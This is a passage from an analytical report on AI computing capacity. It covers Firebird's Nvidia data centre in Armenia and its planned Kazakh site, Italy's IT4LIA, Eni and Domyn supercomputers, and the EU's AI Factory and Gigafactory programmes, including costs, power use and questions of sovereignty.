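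The second phase is already late. In February Firebird promised 50,000 chips in 2026, and in April Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice president of Armenian descent, still expected the second phase by the end of the year. Construction is now due to begin in 2027. Yesayan, one of Firebird's founders, has raised the estimated cost of the phase from about $4 billion to between $7 billion and $8 billion. The first phase was only a month or two behind its original date of mid-2026, which is good for a company that had hardly any track record.

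The expansion would make Armenia a large host of AI computing for its size, but there is little reason to believe it would put the site or the country in the world's top five. Firebird said in February that the finished site would be one of the world's five largest AI clusters. By June the ministry had changed this to the more ambitious claim that Armenia would be one of the five leading countries in AI computing power. Fifty thousand Blackwell chips would be equivalent to roughly 115,000 H100s, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana already has about six times that.

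### Who pays and who uses the chips

Firebird's chief executive is Razmig Hovaghimian, and his fellow founder Alexander Yesayan also speaks for the company in public. Its "founding investor" was the Afeyan Foundation for Armenia, headed by Noubar Afeyan, a venture capitalist who helped launch the drug company Moderna. CoreWeave invested earlier in 2026. At the opening, Firebird (2026) added that Nvidia "intends to invest", but gave no amount. Firebird's shareholders may therefore soon include its chip supplier as well as CoreWeave, which also rents out chips.

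Armenian finance is also involved. Armen Gasparyan, a board member of Ardshinbank, said at the opening that the investment in the project was $450 million, according to Vestnik Kavkaza, a Russian-language news site. He described it as combining bank and investment capital, so the sum is evidently not a loan from Ardshinbank alone. It probably overlaps with, rather than adds to, the $500 million that Firebird and the ministry cite for the first phase.

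A fifth of the capacity is for Armenian users, and Firebird sells the rest to foreign companies. OC Media's *US approves Nvidia chip exports for AI supercomputer project in Armenia* reported the same split in November 2025, when the foreign share was for American firms operating in the region. The first named customer is Perplexity, an American AI search company, which will use the chips for its answer engine and an agent product. This work is mostly inference, and its users do not need to be near Hrazdan.

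The Armenian government is also a customer. In April 2026 it agreed to buy $25 million of computing over five years, according to the Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *Ministry of High-Tech Industry of the Republic of Armenia and Firebird AI* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute will pass the computing on to researchers, startups and public agencies. Hayrapetyan named as a key principle that resources generated in Armenia should primarily serve the local ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 80 split.

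The state's purchase also probably won't cover the fifth of capacity meant for domestic use. A fifth of a $500 million site cost about $100 million to build, and the government will have paid only a quarter of that after five years, when the chips will be old. Unless Firebird gives the state a very large discount, Armenian universities and companies will have to buy the rest themselves, or Firebird will be tempted to sell it to foreign tenants. Still, a fifth of DC-1 is more than 1,200 B200s, a large improvement for Armenian researchers over 64 H100s.

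The site brings few permanent jobs. Critics in 2025 cited a promise of 50, and Hayrapetyan now expects up to 100 skilled employees, with more than 1,000 people building the second phase.

Of the five questions about who "has" a country's chips, only the first, where they are located, has a clearly Armenian answer. An American company owns and operates the chips, foreign firms will do most of the computing, and the US Commerce Department gave the permission.

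### Electricity, water and permits

The difference between the present site and the plan matters most to Armenians because of electricity use. In December 2025 Epress.am's *AI Data Center in Hrazdan Proceeds While Environmental Checks Are Bypassed* calculated that the first phase would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year, or 12 to 13 per cent of national consumption, assuming it drew 100 megawatts continuously. But 100 megawatts was the site's potential capacity, which several newspapers had mistakenly given as the capacity for the first 6,144 chips. At 18 megawatts, the same calculation gives about 158 gigawatt-hours a year, a little over 2 per cent of national consumption.

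The full plan would use far more electricity than Epress.am feared. *What the Firebird AI Data Center Means for Armenia's Environment* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Firebird's chief technology officer, Harut Martirosyan, said the finished data centre would take about 35 per cent of Armenia's "total energy". He most likely meant electricity, and Epress.am's figures support that reading. By those figures, a 300-megawatt site would use somewhat more than a third of the electricity Armenia consumes now, and a 400-megawatt site would use about a third of the country's total once the site's own consumption is included.

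Martirosyan argues that Armenia has electricity to spare, enough even for another data centre half the size of the second phase. There is some support for this. The country supplied its neighbours in Soviet times and kept much of its generating equipment. It exports 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and power stations often have to limit their output when the lines are full. But those exports average only about 170 megawatts, which is nine times what the present site needs but too little for a 300-megawatt site. The rest would have to come from plants that now stand idle or run below capacity.

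Solar power provided over 16 per cent of Armenia's electricity in 2025, but Ara Marjanyan, an energy expert with the UN Development Programme, told Rogers that a data centre needs guaranteed power, which solar cannot provide. That leaves nuclear power and gas. The thermal power station next to the site burns discounted Russian gas and belongs to the Russian state company Gazprom and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan. Silvie Nshanyan, a sustainability consultant with Firebird, admitted that this is a concern. Firebird, an American company with American licences and mainly foreign tenants, will therefore depend at least in part on Russian gas.

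Water seems to be a smaller problem than early reports suggested. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator, in an article first published by Eurasianet, wrote that a data centre of this kind can need over 500,000 gallons (about 1.9 million litres) a day, but that would apply to evaporative cooling. Firebird uses a closed loop, which circulates the same water for several years, and Martirosyan puts the contents at 150 tons, roughly what two Armenians use at home in a year. He also says the amount will stay the same after the expansion, which is harder to accept because cooling twenty times the power should take more pipes and more water to fill them.

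The best-founded criticism is about procedure. The environment ministry confirmed to Epress.am in late 2025 that Firebird had filed no environmental impact assessment. Nobody had held public hearings or consulted residents. The law on such assessments covers mines, dairies and cattle farms but does not explicitly list AI data centres. The high-tech ministry sent Epress.am's questions to Armenia Enterprise, a government-founded body that helps foreign investors. A spokesperson for the town of Hrazdan declined to answer, saying that such a big international company surely knew what it was doing.

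Firebird did file an assessment for the expansion on 19 May 2026, but withdrew the application a month later. The permit process was still under way in September. Local environmental activists told Rogers that they had learnt of the project from the news. Most still support it because they hope it will bring skilled workers to the town, and they want to help monitor it. Alen Amirkhanian, who directs an environmental centre at the American University of Armenia, was more cautious, saying that the country has struggled to govern its resources when dealing with foreign investors.

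### What Washington, Yerevan and Moscow have at stake

Washington gave Armenia access to chips that Pashinyan badly wanted. The concession used no public money and created a sale for Nvidia and Dell. Lebaredian told the Wall Street Journal that "chip diplomacy is front and center" for the administration. Vance spoke in Yerevan of new markets and of jobs for American workers.

The Caspian Policy Center, a Washington think tank, attributes American interest in Armenia mainly to the Middle Corridor, a trade route from Asia to Europe that avoids Russia. The Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity (TRIPP), a planned road and railway through southern Armenia, would be part of it. In a text of 26 May 2026, published by Armenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the United States and Armenia welcomed both the AI memorandum and TRIPP. The two countries have also signed an agreement that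 makes it possible for American reactors to replace Armenia's ageing Soviet nuclear plant.

The risk for the United States is diversion. According to ServerNews, the Biden administration required licences for Armenia partly because it feared that Russia would obtain American hardware through the country. Having an American company run the site for American tenants reduces this risk, because there are fewer unfamiliar parties to check. It also gives Washington considerable influence, since Firebird will need permission even to replace the first chips when they wear out or become obsolete in a few years.

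The Armenian government's interest is partly economic and partly political. The peace treaty is still unsigned, and Pashinyan has had to persuade voters that peace with Azerbaijan is worth the concessions. Senator Steve Daines, a frequent visitor to the region, called Firebird "the most tangible thing" that Pashinyan can point to. The prime minister's office describes the agreements with Washington, including the one on AI, as peace dividends. Pashinyan won re-election in June 2026, two months before the opening, but it is impossible to tell how much the chips helped.

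The Armenian Mirror-Spectator also suggested that the project might help Armenia regain military parity with Azerbaijan, whose drones were decisive in the 2020 war. This seems far-fetched, because the published plans are commercial and a rented AI cluster does not provide an army with drones or drone pilots.

Russia stands to lose influence over Armenia, which froze its participation in Moscow's military alliance in 2024, and Russian officials have argued against the data centre. Deputy Prime Minister Alexey Overchuk said in an interview (TASS's *Ordinary Armenian consumers will pay for Western data centers*) that Western countries move data centres abroad to spare their own voters higher electricity prices, and that Armenian households will pay instead. In the same interview, he predicted almost no jobs and called collecting tax from such companies "an art form in itself", as quoted in ARKA's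 *Yerevan will "reap little from the construction of Western data centers* (2026). He also warned against confusing access to a technology with ownership of it.

Overchuk has an obvious motive, but he is partly right. A hundred jobs is very few for $500 million, and Armenia does not own the chips. The claim about household bills is a forecast that could come true if the expansion requires new power lines or more expensive fuel and Firebird's tariff does not cover the cost. At 18 megawatts, the effect on bills must be slight.

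In October 2026 Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, went further and warned that Western intelligence services could use the centre against Russia and Iran, as reported in Minval Politika's *В Совбезе РФ заявили, что дата-центр в Армении может использоваться против Азербайджана*. He added that because Firebird is subject to American law, the US could see all data on its servers without Armenia's consent. American courts can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, but this requires a legal process in each case and does not give the US general access. The same applies to the American cloud services that governments across Europe use. Armenian ministries would still be wise to keep secret files elsewhere.

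Others used forgery. *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, traces three fake videos from the weeks before the opening to CopyCop, a Russian influence network. The first imitated the technology site TechCrunch and warned of an imminent earthquake. The second, in the name of a Gizmodo journalist, predicted that power cuts would ruin the investors. The third, supposedly from Iran's armed forces, presented the data centre as a military target. The first had few viewers, but the third had over 1.6 million views. Recorded Future identified the network partly from the code of a fake TechCrunch website, which matched that of earlier forgeries.

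Moscow has more leverage over Armenia through gas than through videos. The Kremlin has signalled that Armenia will keep its low gas price only if it stays in Russia's regional organisations. If the price rose, the data centre would cost more to run, and the increase would matter more the larger the site had become.

### Kazakhstan

When Firebird received its first Armenian licence, Hovaghimian told Bloomberg that the company now understood the export standards and could apply them in other markets, and that it was already discussing this with BIS. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, attended the opening at Hrazdan. Firebird announced there that it had secured 125 megawatts at Data Center Valley, a state-backed development in Kazakhstan's northern Pavlodar region, with approval from the Kazakh government and authorisation from BIS.

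In October, UA.News' *Firebird.ai receives license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan* reported that the licence is for 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Firebird may import about as many into Armenia. The company is building the data centre with Kazakhtelecom, the national telecommunications company, and plans to open the first phase in the third quarter of 2027. A second phase could bring its capacity in Kazakhstan to 500 megawatts.

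Firebird's building was still at the excavation stage in early November, when the head of Kazakhtelecom, Bagdat Musin, told the prime minister that this work was 70 per cent complete (Trend's *Kazakhstan signs data center deals with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid, Firebird*). Musin gave the building's capacity as 164 megawatts, not 125. Either the plan has grown since August or, as perhaps at Hrazdan, one number is for the computers and the other for the entire building. The 45,000 licensed chips would need less than 125 megawatts.

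Firebird is one of several companies in the valley, which is meant to reach one gigawatt by 2029 but has no data centres running yet. Builders have started on the foundations of another, 68-megawatt data centre, due in the second quarter of 2027, and a third, of 72 megawatts, should follow at the end of that year. Together with Firebird's building, this makes 304 megawatts with a completion date, less than a third of the planned total. Another 480 megawatts depend on preliminary agreements with Firebird, the investment company Gaw Capital and the cloud company Boosteroid. The remaining 240 or so depend on negotiations with three more firms, including China Energy, which would find it harder than the others to get a licence for American chips.

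The AI computing capacity already operating in Kazakhstan belongs to the state. In July 2025 the government opened a supercomputer in Astana called Alem.cloud, with Nvidia H200 chips and a stated speed of about 2 exaflops at 8-bit precision. That speed implies roughly 1,000 chips, or about 500 if the figure includes sparsity. Firebird's 45,000 chips would have at least a hundred times the capacity, but the government will have to negotiate or pay for a share of them, whereas it can decide who uses Alem.cloud. A thousand chips are enough to adapt an existing model to the Kazakh language, which Madiyev has named as a national aim.

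The government also deals with Nvidia directly. On 23 October 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and Huang discussed cooperation between Nvidia and Kazakh companies, and Huang suggested that Kazakhstan use its energy resources to power data centres. Apart from Firebird's licence, UA.News mentions no new chip order from the talks.

Armenia under Pashinyan has turned from Moscow to Washington, while Kazakhstan under Tokayev has tried to work with both the US and China. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, and WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI. A draft note by the US State Department would have barred WAICO members from Pax Silica, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said that Central Asian countries may work with whomever they like on AI infrastructure. For now Kazakhstan can belong to both, but its chips depend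 on licences that a later secretary might view differently.

### The two-gigawatt target

Firebird announced at the opening of DC-1 that it aims to have two gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2028, in Armenia, Kazakhstan and other "frontier markets". Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* repeats the target and describes it as a roadmap that Nvidia supports.

Two gigawatts is about 133 times what Firebird had running that day. To reach it in the remaining 29 months, the company would have to add nearly 70 megawatts a month, or between four and five buildings the size of DC-1. So far it has completed one such building in six months. That comparison somewhat understates how fast Firebird could build, because companies put up large data centres in parallel and a 125-megawatt building does not take eight times as long as a 15-megawatt one. But neither of the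 larger buildings Firebird has planned for 2027 is finished, and it does not yet have its permits at Hrazdan.

The known projects also fall short of the target. If Hrazdan reaches 300 megawatts and Kazakhstan the full 500, Firebird will have 800. The other 1,200 would have to be in countries it has not named, where it would still need grid connections, permits and probably American licences. The licences announced so far cover about 92,000 chips across both countries, which would use roughly 250 megawatts at DC-1's power per chip. At DC-1's cost per megawatt, the whole programme would need some $65 billion, while Firebird's largest completed project cost half a billion dollars.

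Nvidia's support should help Firebird find chips and lenders sooner than it could alone. Reaching a few hundred megawatts by the end of 2028 looks possible. Reaching two gigawatts by then would require Firebird to find more than half of its sites, and most of its money and licences, in about two years. The first major test comes in the third quarter of 2027, when the Pavlodar data centre is due to open with more than seven times as many chips as Hrazdan has now.

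## Italy: a publicly funded supercomputer and private projects

Italy can generally buy AI chips without an American licence, but its main public project is behind Firebird's. The European Union chose the project, called IT4LIA, in December 2024, half a year before Firebird presented its plans in Paris. In June 2026, two months before the opening at Hrazdan, the Italian machine had still not been installed. The largest machine with AI chips known to be running in Italy belongs to the energy company Eni.

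### IT4LIA in Bologna

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers for the European Union together with the countries that host them. According to IFAB's *IT4LIA AI Factory* (2025), EuroHPC selected seven AI Factories, which are publicly funded AI computing centres, on 10 December 2024. One was IT4LIA, at the Tecnopolo research campus in Bologna.

CINECA, a non-profit consortium founded in 1969, coordinates the project and will run the machine. Its members include two ministries and 71 universities. *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation* (Bassini, 2025) puts CINECA's staff at about 1,000 and its annual budget at about €130 million. The project's foreign partners are Slovenia's academic network ARNES and two Austrian organisations, Advanced Computing Austria and the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology.

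The whole project costs about €420 million. LineaEDP, an Italian trade publication, reports that the European Commission, through EuroHPC, and the Italian government contribute equally, with some additional funding from Austria, Slovenia and Italian institutions. EuroHPC JU (2026) set aside €290 million of this to buy, deliver, install and maintain the machine, more than twice what CINECA spends in a year. The remaining €130 million or so presumably pays for staff, user services and running costs.

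The award notice, EuroHPC JU's *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026), lists five bids. EuroHPC picked the winner on 16 March 2026 and signed a six-year contract on 14 April. The winning bid was €290 million, exactly the buyer's estimate, so the bidders probably competed on how powerful a machine they would supply for a fixed sum.

The winners were the Italian branch of Dell and E4 Computer Engineering, a small company from Scandiano, about an hour from Bologna. As the lead supplier, E4 designs the system, installs the AI software and deals with CINECA on behalf of all the suppliers. Dell provides the main servers, assembles the racks and keeps technicians and spare parts on site.

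The machine will have over 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in more than 2,000 servers. IT-Online gives Nvidia's figures for its speed as 82 exaflops for training, in 8-bit arithmetic, and 164 for inference, in 4-bit. Both evidently include sparsity, because 164 exaflops is about 20,000 trillion operations a second per chip. Without sparsity, the 8-bit rate is therefore about 41 exaflops, or roughly 21,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 times the capacity of Firebird's first building, but only about 0.07 per cent of the world's stock in mid-2026.

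IFAB also describes the machine as four times more powerful for standard applications and forty times more powerful for AI, presumably compared with Leonardo, CINECA's current supercomputer. Leonardo has over 15,000 A100-generation Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, the new machine is therefore about four times as powerful for AI too. The ratio gets close to forty only if one compares the new machine's 4-bit speed with sparsity to Leonardo's dense 16-bit speed.

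A separate section for inference will use accelerators from Axelera AI and central processors from SiPearl, both designed in Europe. EuroHPC has not said how large this section will be, and the 164 exaflops come entirely from Nvidia's chips. The section will probably benefit the two chip designers most, by giving them a public customer and a chance to test their chips on real users' work.

### Whether it is running

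Italy's publicly funded AI supercomputer is probably not running yet. EuroHPC JU originally expected it at the beginning of 2026, but opened the tender only in October 2025 and had not chosen a supplier by the start of 2026. In June 2026 the Italian research ministry and CINECA presented five other new systems in Bologna, and Adnkronos' *Al Cineca di Bologna 5 nuovi supercomputer (AI, Quantum) da 89 mln* noted that the AI machine was still to come. Nvidia also listed it as in development that month.

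CINECA does not seem to have announced a start since then. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, which covers the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, does not name IT4LIA among the new systems. This is only weak evidence that IT4LIA has not started, because operators submit their machines voluntarily and many AI clusters never appear in the ranking.

The machine is financed and ordered, but it is unclear whether the chips have arrived. The delay has already reduced the benefit Italy hoped for, because the world's computing capacity more than tripled in the 16 months between the selection and the contract. Firebird opened about 14 months after its public launch, even though it needed an American licence and a new building. CINECA already had a finished data centre and needed no licence, but it had to wait for a European tender.

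### Who may use it and what they get

CINECA opened the service before the new machine was ready. Since April 2025, it has given companies and researchers time on its existing systems, mainly Leonardo, which dates from 2022. An upgrade called LISA adds 1,328 newer Nvidia chips, according to the company, and a cloud system called GAIA has about 160.

The new machine is mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, though researchers, public bodies and large companies may also use it. Access is free for start-ups, small firms and public administrations, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna, the regional government. Applicants from anywhere in Europe can request time on the Bologna machine through the European calls.

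An applicant answers a call for projects and chooses a track according to how much computing it needs. CINECA measures this in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being the use of one chip for an hour. Scipione (2026), in *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*, sets out the tracks as they stood in March:

| Applicant | European calls, GPU-hours | National calls, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Playground: 5,000 | 1,500 |
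| | Fast Lane: 10,000 to 50,000 | 10,000 |
| | Large Scale: over 50,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| Researcher | AI for Science: 80,000 to 360,000 | 1,000 |
| | | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| | | 10,000 to 250,000 |

At least some of the national tracks were still marked "available soon". The smallest European grant lets a company run eight chips for 26 days, which is enough to test an idea or adapt a small model. The largest grant for researchers provides the equivalent of 500 chips for a month.

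Users can also get help with preparing data, setting up a model and checking that it complies with European law. This help may matter as much as the chips to a firm that has never used a supercomputer. The new machine is meant to offer both the queues that scientists traditionally use, where they submit a job and come back for the result, and the interactive access that companies are used to from cloud services. It is also meant to provide ready-made software environments.

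By March 2026 CINECA had allocated 38 million GPU-hours to 461 AI projects, an average of 82,000 per project. The total is enough to occupy every chip in Leonardo for about 105 days. Scipione counts 147 users under the European calls for industry, of which 109 were start-ups and smaller firms, so the service reaches the companies it was designed for.

The total is small compared with what a leading AI company uses. If all the hours were on Leonardo's chips, the 461 projects shared the equivalent of about 12 million H100 hours, roughly what it would take in practice to train one model the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Scipione's figures also cover only what CINECA allocated, not how many projects led to a product, a published model or a scientific result.

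Nvidia credits CINECA with helping larger users, the French company Mistral and the Milanese company Domyn, to scale up their AI code. In June 2026 a consortium led by Domyn, with Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, won a European Commission competition to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC's whole network for a year, according to CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?*. The model should have over 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

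### Eni's supercomputers

Eni keeps two supercomputers at Ferrera Erbognone, south-west of Milan, and uses them mostly for geology, materials research and simulations of carbon storage and nuclear fusion. HPC6 started in November 2024. HPC7 has been running since June 2026 and has 13,920 AMD MI300A chips and a maximum power draw of 9.4 megawatts, according to Teleborsa's *Eni avvia il supercomputer HPC7* (2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* lists the two machines as sixth and eighth in the world in November.

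That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, but the MI300A is also a capable AI chip. AMD rates its dense 8-bit speed as almost the same as an H100's, so HPC7 is equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. This is more than twice the combined capacity of Leonardo and LISA, and two thirds of what IT4LIA will have.

In July 2026 Eni offered part of this capacity to outsiders. Linkiesta's *Eni apre il proprio supercalcolo all’ecosistema italiano dell’innovazione* (2026) names Domyn, the drug company Dompé and the Bruno Kessler research foundation among the first to express interest. They will get AI services for projects of interest to both them and Eni, so Eni decides which projects qualify. A start-up with no connection to Eni's business would do better to apply to CINECA.

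Bassini lists managing Eni's supercomputers among CINECA's tasks. This consortium therefore has much of the Italian experience in running machines of this size.

### Domyn's Colosseum

Domyn, called iGenius until 2025, sells AI models to banks, insurers, governments and other customers that want to own the model they use. In May 2025 it announced a supercomputer in southern Italy called Colosseum, in partnership with Core42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The Middle East AI News article *G42, iGenius to build €1B AI supercomputer in Italy* reported that Colosseum would go live that summer.

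More than a year later, it was still unclear whether any of Colosseum was working. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) said both that Domyn was building Colosseum and that the machine "runs" 80 Nvidia racks. CzechCrunch also described it as under construction. No opening had been announced, so it is safer to count Colosseum as unfinished.

Colosseum's 80 racks of 72 chips would hold 5,760 chips in total, and the stated 115 exaflops again fits 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Colosseum would therefore have the equivalent of about 14,500 H100s, the same as HPC7. The stated power of 7 megawatts looks too low, because it leaves about 1,200 watts per chip, half the figure for Firebird.

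Domyn has trained large models without Colosseum. It used over 3,000 H100s in Nvidia's cloud for two months to train its 355-billion-parameter model, according to Nvidia's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries*. With Colosseum, Domyn would use its own chips instead of rented ones.

About 90 per cent of the $1.1 billion that Domyn raised in August 2026 is debt. The company plans to spend $10 billion over three years, according to Sergie (2026) in *AI firm Domyn bets on regulated industries to chase $1 trillion future*. Stanciuc puts its recurring revenue only in the tens of millions a year, so the $10 billion is best treated as an ambition until lenders or partners commit the money.

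### The planned campus at Ferrera Erbognone

By far the largest Italian project has not been built. In July 2025 Eni and Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, signed a preliminary agreement for an AI campus at Ferrera Erbognone with 500 megawatts of power for the computers alone (Eni, 2025). The campus is part of a partnership between Italy and the United Arab Emirates that aims for up to one gigawatt.

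The European Commission cleared the joint venture in August 2026, according to il Giornale's *Eni-Khazna, l’energia italiana accende i data center dell’IA* (2026). If each chip used as much power as Firebird's, 500 megawatts would supply about 200,000 Blackwell chips, 25 times as many as IT4LIA. Adnkronos' *Eni apre i supercomputer alle imprese* reports that the campus may also become the core of Italy's bid for a European AI Gigafactory.

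| Machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents, roughly | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo and LISA | Over 16,000 Nvidia | 6,000 | Running |
| Eni's HPC7 | 13,920 AMD | 14,000 | Running since June 2026 |
| Colosseum | 5,760 Nvidia | 14,500 | Apparently unfinished in August 2026 |
| IT4LIA | Over 8,000 Nvidia | 21,000 | Ordered; awaiting installation in June 2026 |
| Eni and Khazna's campus | Perhaps 200,000 | Over 450,000 | Joint venture cleared, not built |

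### Telecoms firms and cloud companies

The telecoms company Fastweb + Vodafone already runs an Nvidia cluster for businesses and public bodies, and has its own Italian language model, MIIA. In October 2026 it announced that it would add Nvidia's B300 chips within weeks, but Assodigitale's *Fastweb + Vodafone potenzierà il supercomputer per l’AI delle imprese* (2026) notes that the company did not say how many. Each server holds eight chips, so matching IT4LIA would take about a thousand servers. The company has probably ordered far fewer, since it is adding capacity for its business customers.

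Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all operate cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve one area) in northern Italy. Many Italian firms that use AI probably depend on these regions more than on any machine in the table. But the companies do not publish how many AI chips each region has, and a customer in Milan may be using chips in Ireland or Sweden. Any ranking of Italian sites may therefore omit some of the largest.

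### Electricity, grid connections and permits

Electricity is expensive in Italy because gas-fired power stations usually set the price. The wholesale price averaged about €108 per megawatt-hour in 2024, compared with about €58 in France. If IT4LIA needs as much power per chip as Firebird's building, it will draw about 20 megawatts, and running it at full load for a year would cost about €19 million at Italy's 2024 wholesale price. Over the six-year contract, electricity would use up most of the €130 million the project has left after buying the machine.

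A public centre can absorb such a cost more easily than a company that competes for tenants. For the 500-megawatt campus, the difference between Italian and French electricity prices is nearly €220 million a year. Eni produces gas and has a gas-fired power station at Ferrera Erbognone, which may be why the project is there. The solar plant at Eni's present data centre has a capacity of one megawatt, about a ninth of what HPC7 alone can draw.

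Italy as a whole could supply the campus, which would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.4 per cent of the country's consumption. Firebird's full plan would take about a third of Armenia's. Grid connections are a more immediate problem. Developers have asked Terna, the national grid operator, to connect tens of gigawatts of data centres, while Italy's peak demand is around 60 gigawatts. Most of these projects will probably never be built, but Terna has to study the requests, and speculative ones can delay serious ones.

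The Commission's clearance of Eni and Khazna's joint venture deals only with competition. It does not give them a building permit, an environmental approval or a grid connection. IT4LIA avoids most of these requirements because it goes into a data centre that already houses Leonardo.

### Are American chips in Bologna sovereign?

The people behind IT4LIA often call it sovereign. Gabriella Scipione, who directs supercomputing at CINECA, speaks of a "secure, sovereign" environment and of technological autonomy. E4 describes the system on its website as built entirely with European technologies, according to Key4biz's *Il supercomputer IT4LIA arriva al Dama Tecnopolo di Bologna*. That is wrong about the 8,000 Nvidia chips and the Dell servers. It could be true only of the inference section, and American export law may cover even that section's chips.

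The government has a more defensible argument. In October 2026 Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for innovation, opened a quantum computer in Como made by the North American company D-Wave. Key4biz's *Quantum, Butti* reports that he told the audience not to fear American technology, because an Italian research centre would govern the machine. His reasoning fits IT4LIA, which he was not discussing, much better than it would fit Firebird's site in Armenia. IT4LIA's chips will be in Italy, a European body is buying them, an Italian consortium will run them and Europeans will use them.

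This protects Italy in daily use. CINECA can decide which projects run, keep their data in Bologna and refuse a foreign company's request to take over the capacity. An American court cannot simply order it to hand over files, as it could an American cloud provider. If relations with Washington broke down, the installed chips would keep working.

But control of an installed machine does not guarantee access to the next one. CINECA will depend on Dell for spare parts and on Nvidia for software updates. Washington could also start to require a licence for exports to Italy, as it did for Singapore, though a sudden ban is unlikely. The Bologna supercomputer therefore does not give Italy computing power that nobody else can withhold.

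Others defend the investment on economic grounds. Key4biz's *Bologna sempre più hub per l'indipendenza digitale Ue* warns of "techno-feudalism" under foreign private platforms and argues that a young Italian founder can now train a model in Bologna on equal terms with an American one. This is nearly true for a small start-up, and free chips may give it an advantage. It stops being true once the company needs thousands of chips for months, because it would have to take them from hundreds of other projects or rent them elsewhere.

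Domyn's position is also mixed. It offers customers a model they can own, but it is building its computer with Nvidia and an Emirati group and distributes its models through Microsoft. One reason customers might still want these models is that the United States has restricted foreigners' access to the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as CzechCrunch mentions. An open model trained on European machines would remain available whatever the US government decided, though it would have to be good enough to use.

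IT4LIA's supply contract runs until April 2032. By then the GB200s will be long out of date, and CINECA will probably have to buy American chips again unless a European designer can offer one that handles training as well as inference.

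## The European Union's AI Factories and planned Gigafactories

IT4LIA belongs to a network of 19 AI Factories that the European Union is setting up with its member states. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger centres, called AI Gigafactories, but it has not yet awarded a contract. In an AI Factory, public bodies buy the machine and give away most of its computing time, whereas a Gigafactory would belong to private companies and have public bodies among its customers.

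### How EuroHPC works

EuroHPC, which is buying IT4LIA, is a joint body of the EU and participating states, including non-EU countries such as Norway and Türkiye. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The largest are JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France.

The EU typically pays about half the cost of each machine, and the host country and any partner countries pay the rest. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of the computing time to applicants from all the participating states, and the host and its partners allocate the rest. This is why CINECA in Bologna has both European and national calls for applications.

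EUbusiness puts the total cost of the first seven AI Factories at €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU. That is an average of about €215 million each, roughly half the cost of IT4LIA.

### Which countries have a machine

EuroHPC chose the hosts in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025. Germany, Poland and Spain have two AI Factories each.

| Place in the network | EU member states |
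|---|---|
| Hosts an AI Factory | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| Has an antenna | Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, Slovakia |
| Neither | Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Portugal |

An antenna is a support office without a large computer of its own. Its staff help local start-ups and small firms free of charge and arrange remote access to a partner's computer. The other six of the 13 antennas are outside the EU, in Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The four member states in the last row can still apply for computing time through the European calls. Denmark and Estonia are also partners in the Finnish AI Factory, and Portugal is a partner in the one in Barcelona.

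Several very small countries, such as Luxembourg and Slovenia, are hosts, while Ireland and Belgium, which are larger, only have access. This makes little difference to a start-up that needs eight chips for a month, because it would use the machine over a network in either case. A host gains more from having its own share of the computing time and from training the staff who run the machine. But a country in the first row may not have its new machine running yet, as the delay in Bologna shows.

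### How large the AI Factories are

The Council of the EU (2025) wrote that the most advanced AI Factories would have "up to" 25,000 advanced processors. Some press reports mistakenly give this maximum as the average for an AI Factory. The largest, JUPITER, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

Most of the others are far smaller. Sweden's Mimer has 400 chips and Stuttgart's HammerHAI has over 850. Even if all of these are Blackwells, the two machines equal only about 1,000 and 2,000 H100s. The budgets are also too small for an average of 25,000. IT4LIA's contract is €290 million for a little over 8,000 chips, and at that price €215 million would buy about 6,000.

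In June 2026, Nvidia counted 35 new systems in 23 countries. This is a vendor's figure, and that month the company was also promoting machines still in development, including IT4LIA. The count gives a rough idea of how many customers Nvidia has found, but not of how much computing capacity they have running.

### What a Gigafactory has to be

The EU opened the Gigafactory tender on 30 July 2026. In its *Tender Specifications* (2026), EuroHPC JU divides the sites into two classes, or lots, and each site's construction into two phases.

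| | Lot 1, up to four medium sites | Lot 2, up to three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in phase 1, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum in phase 2, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in phase 1, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in phase 2, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Power for the computers in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

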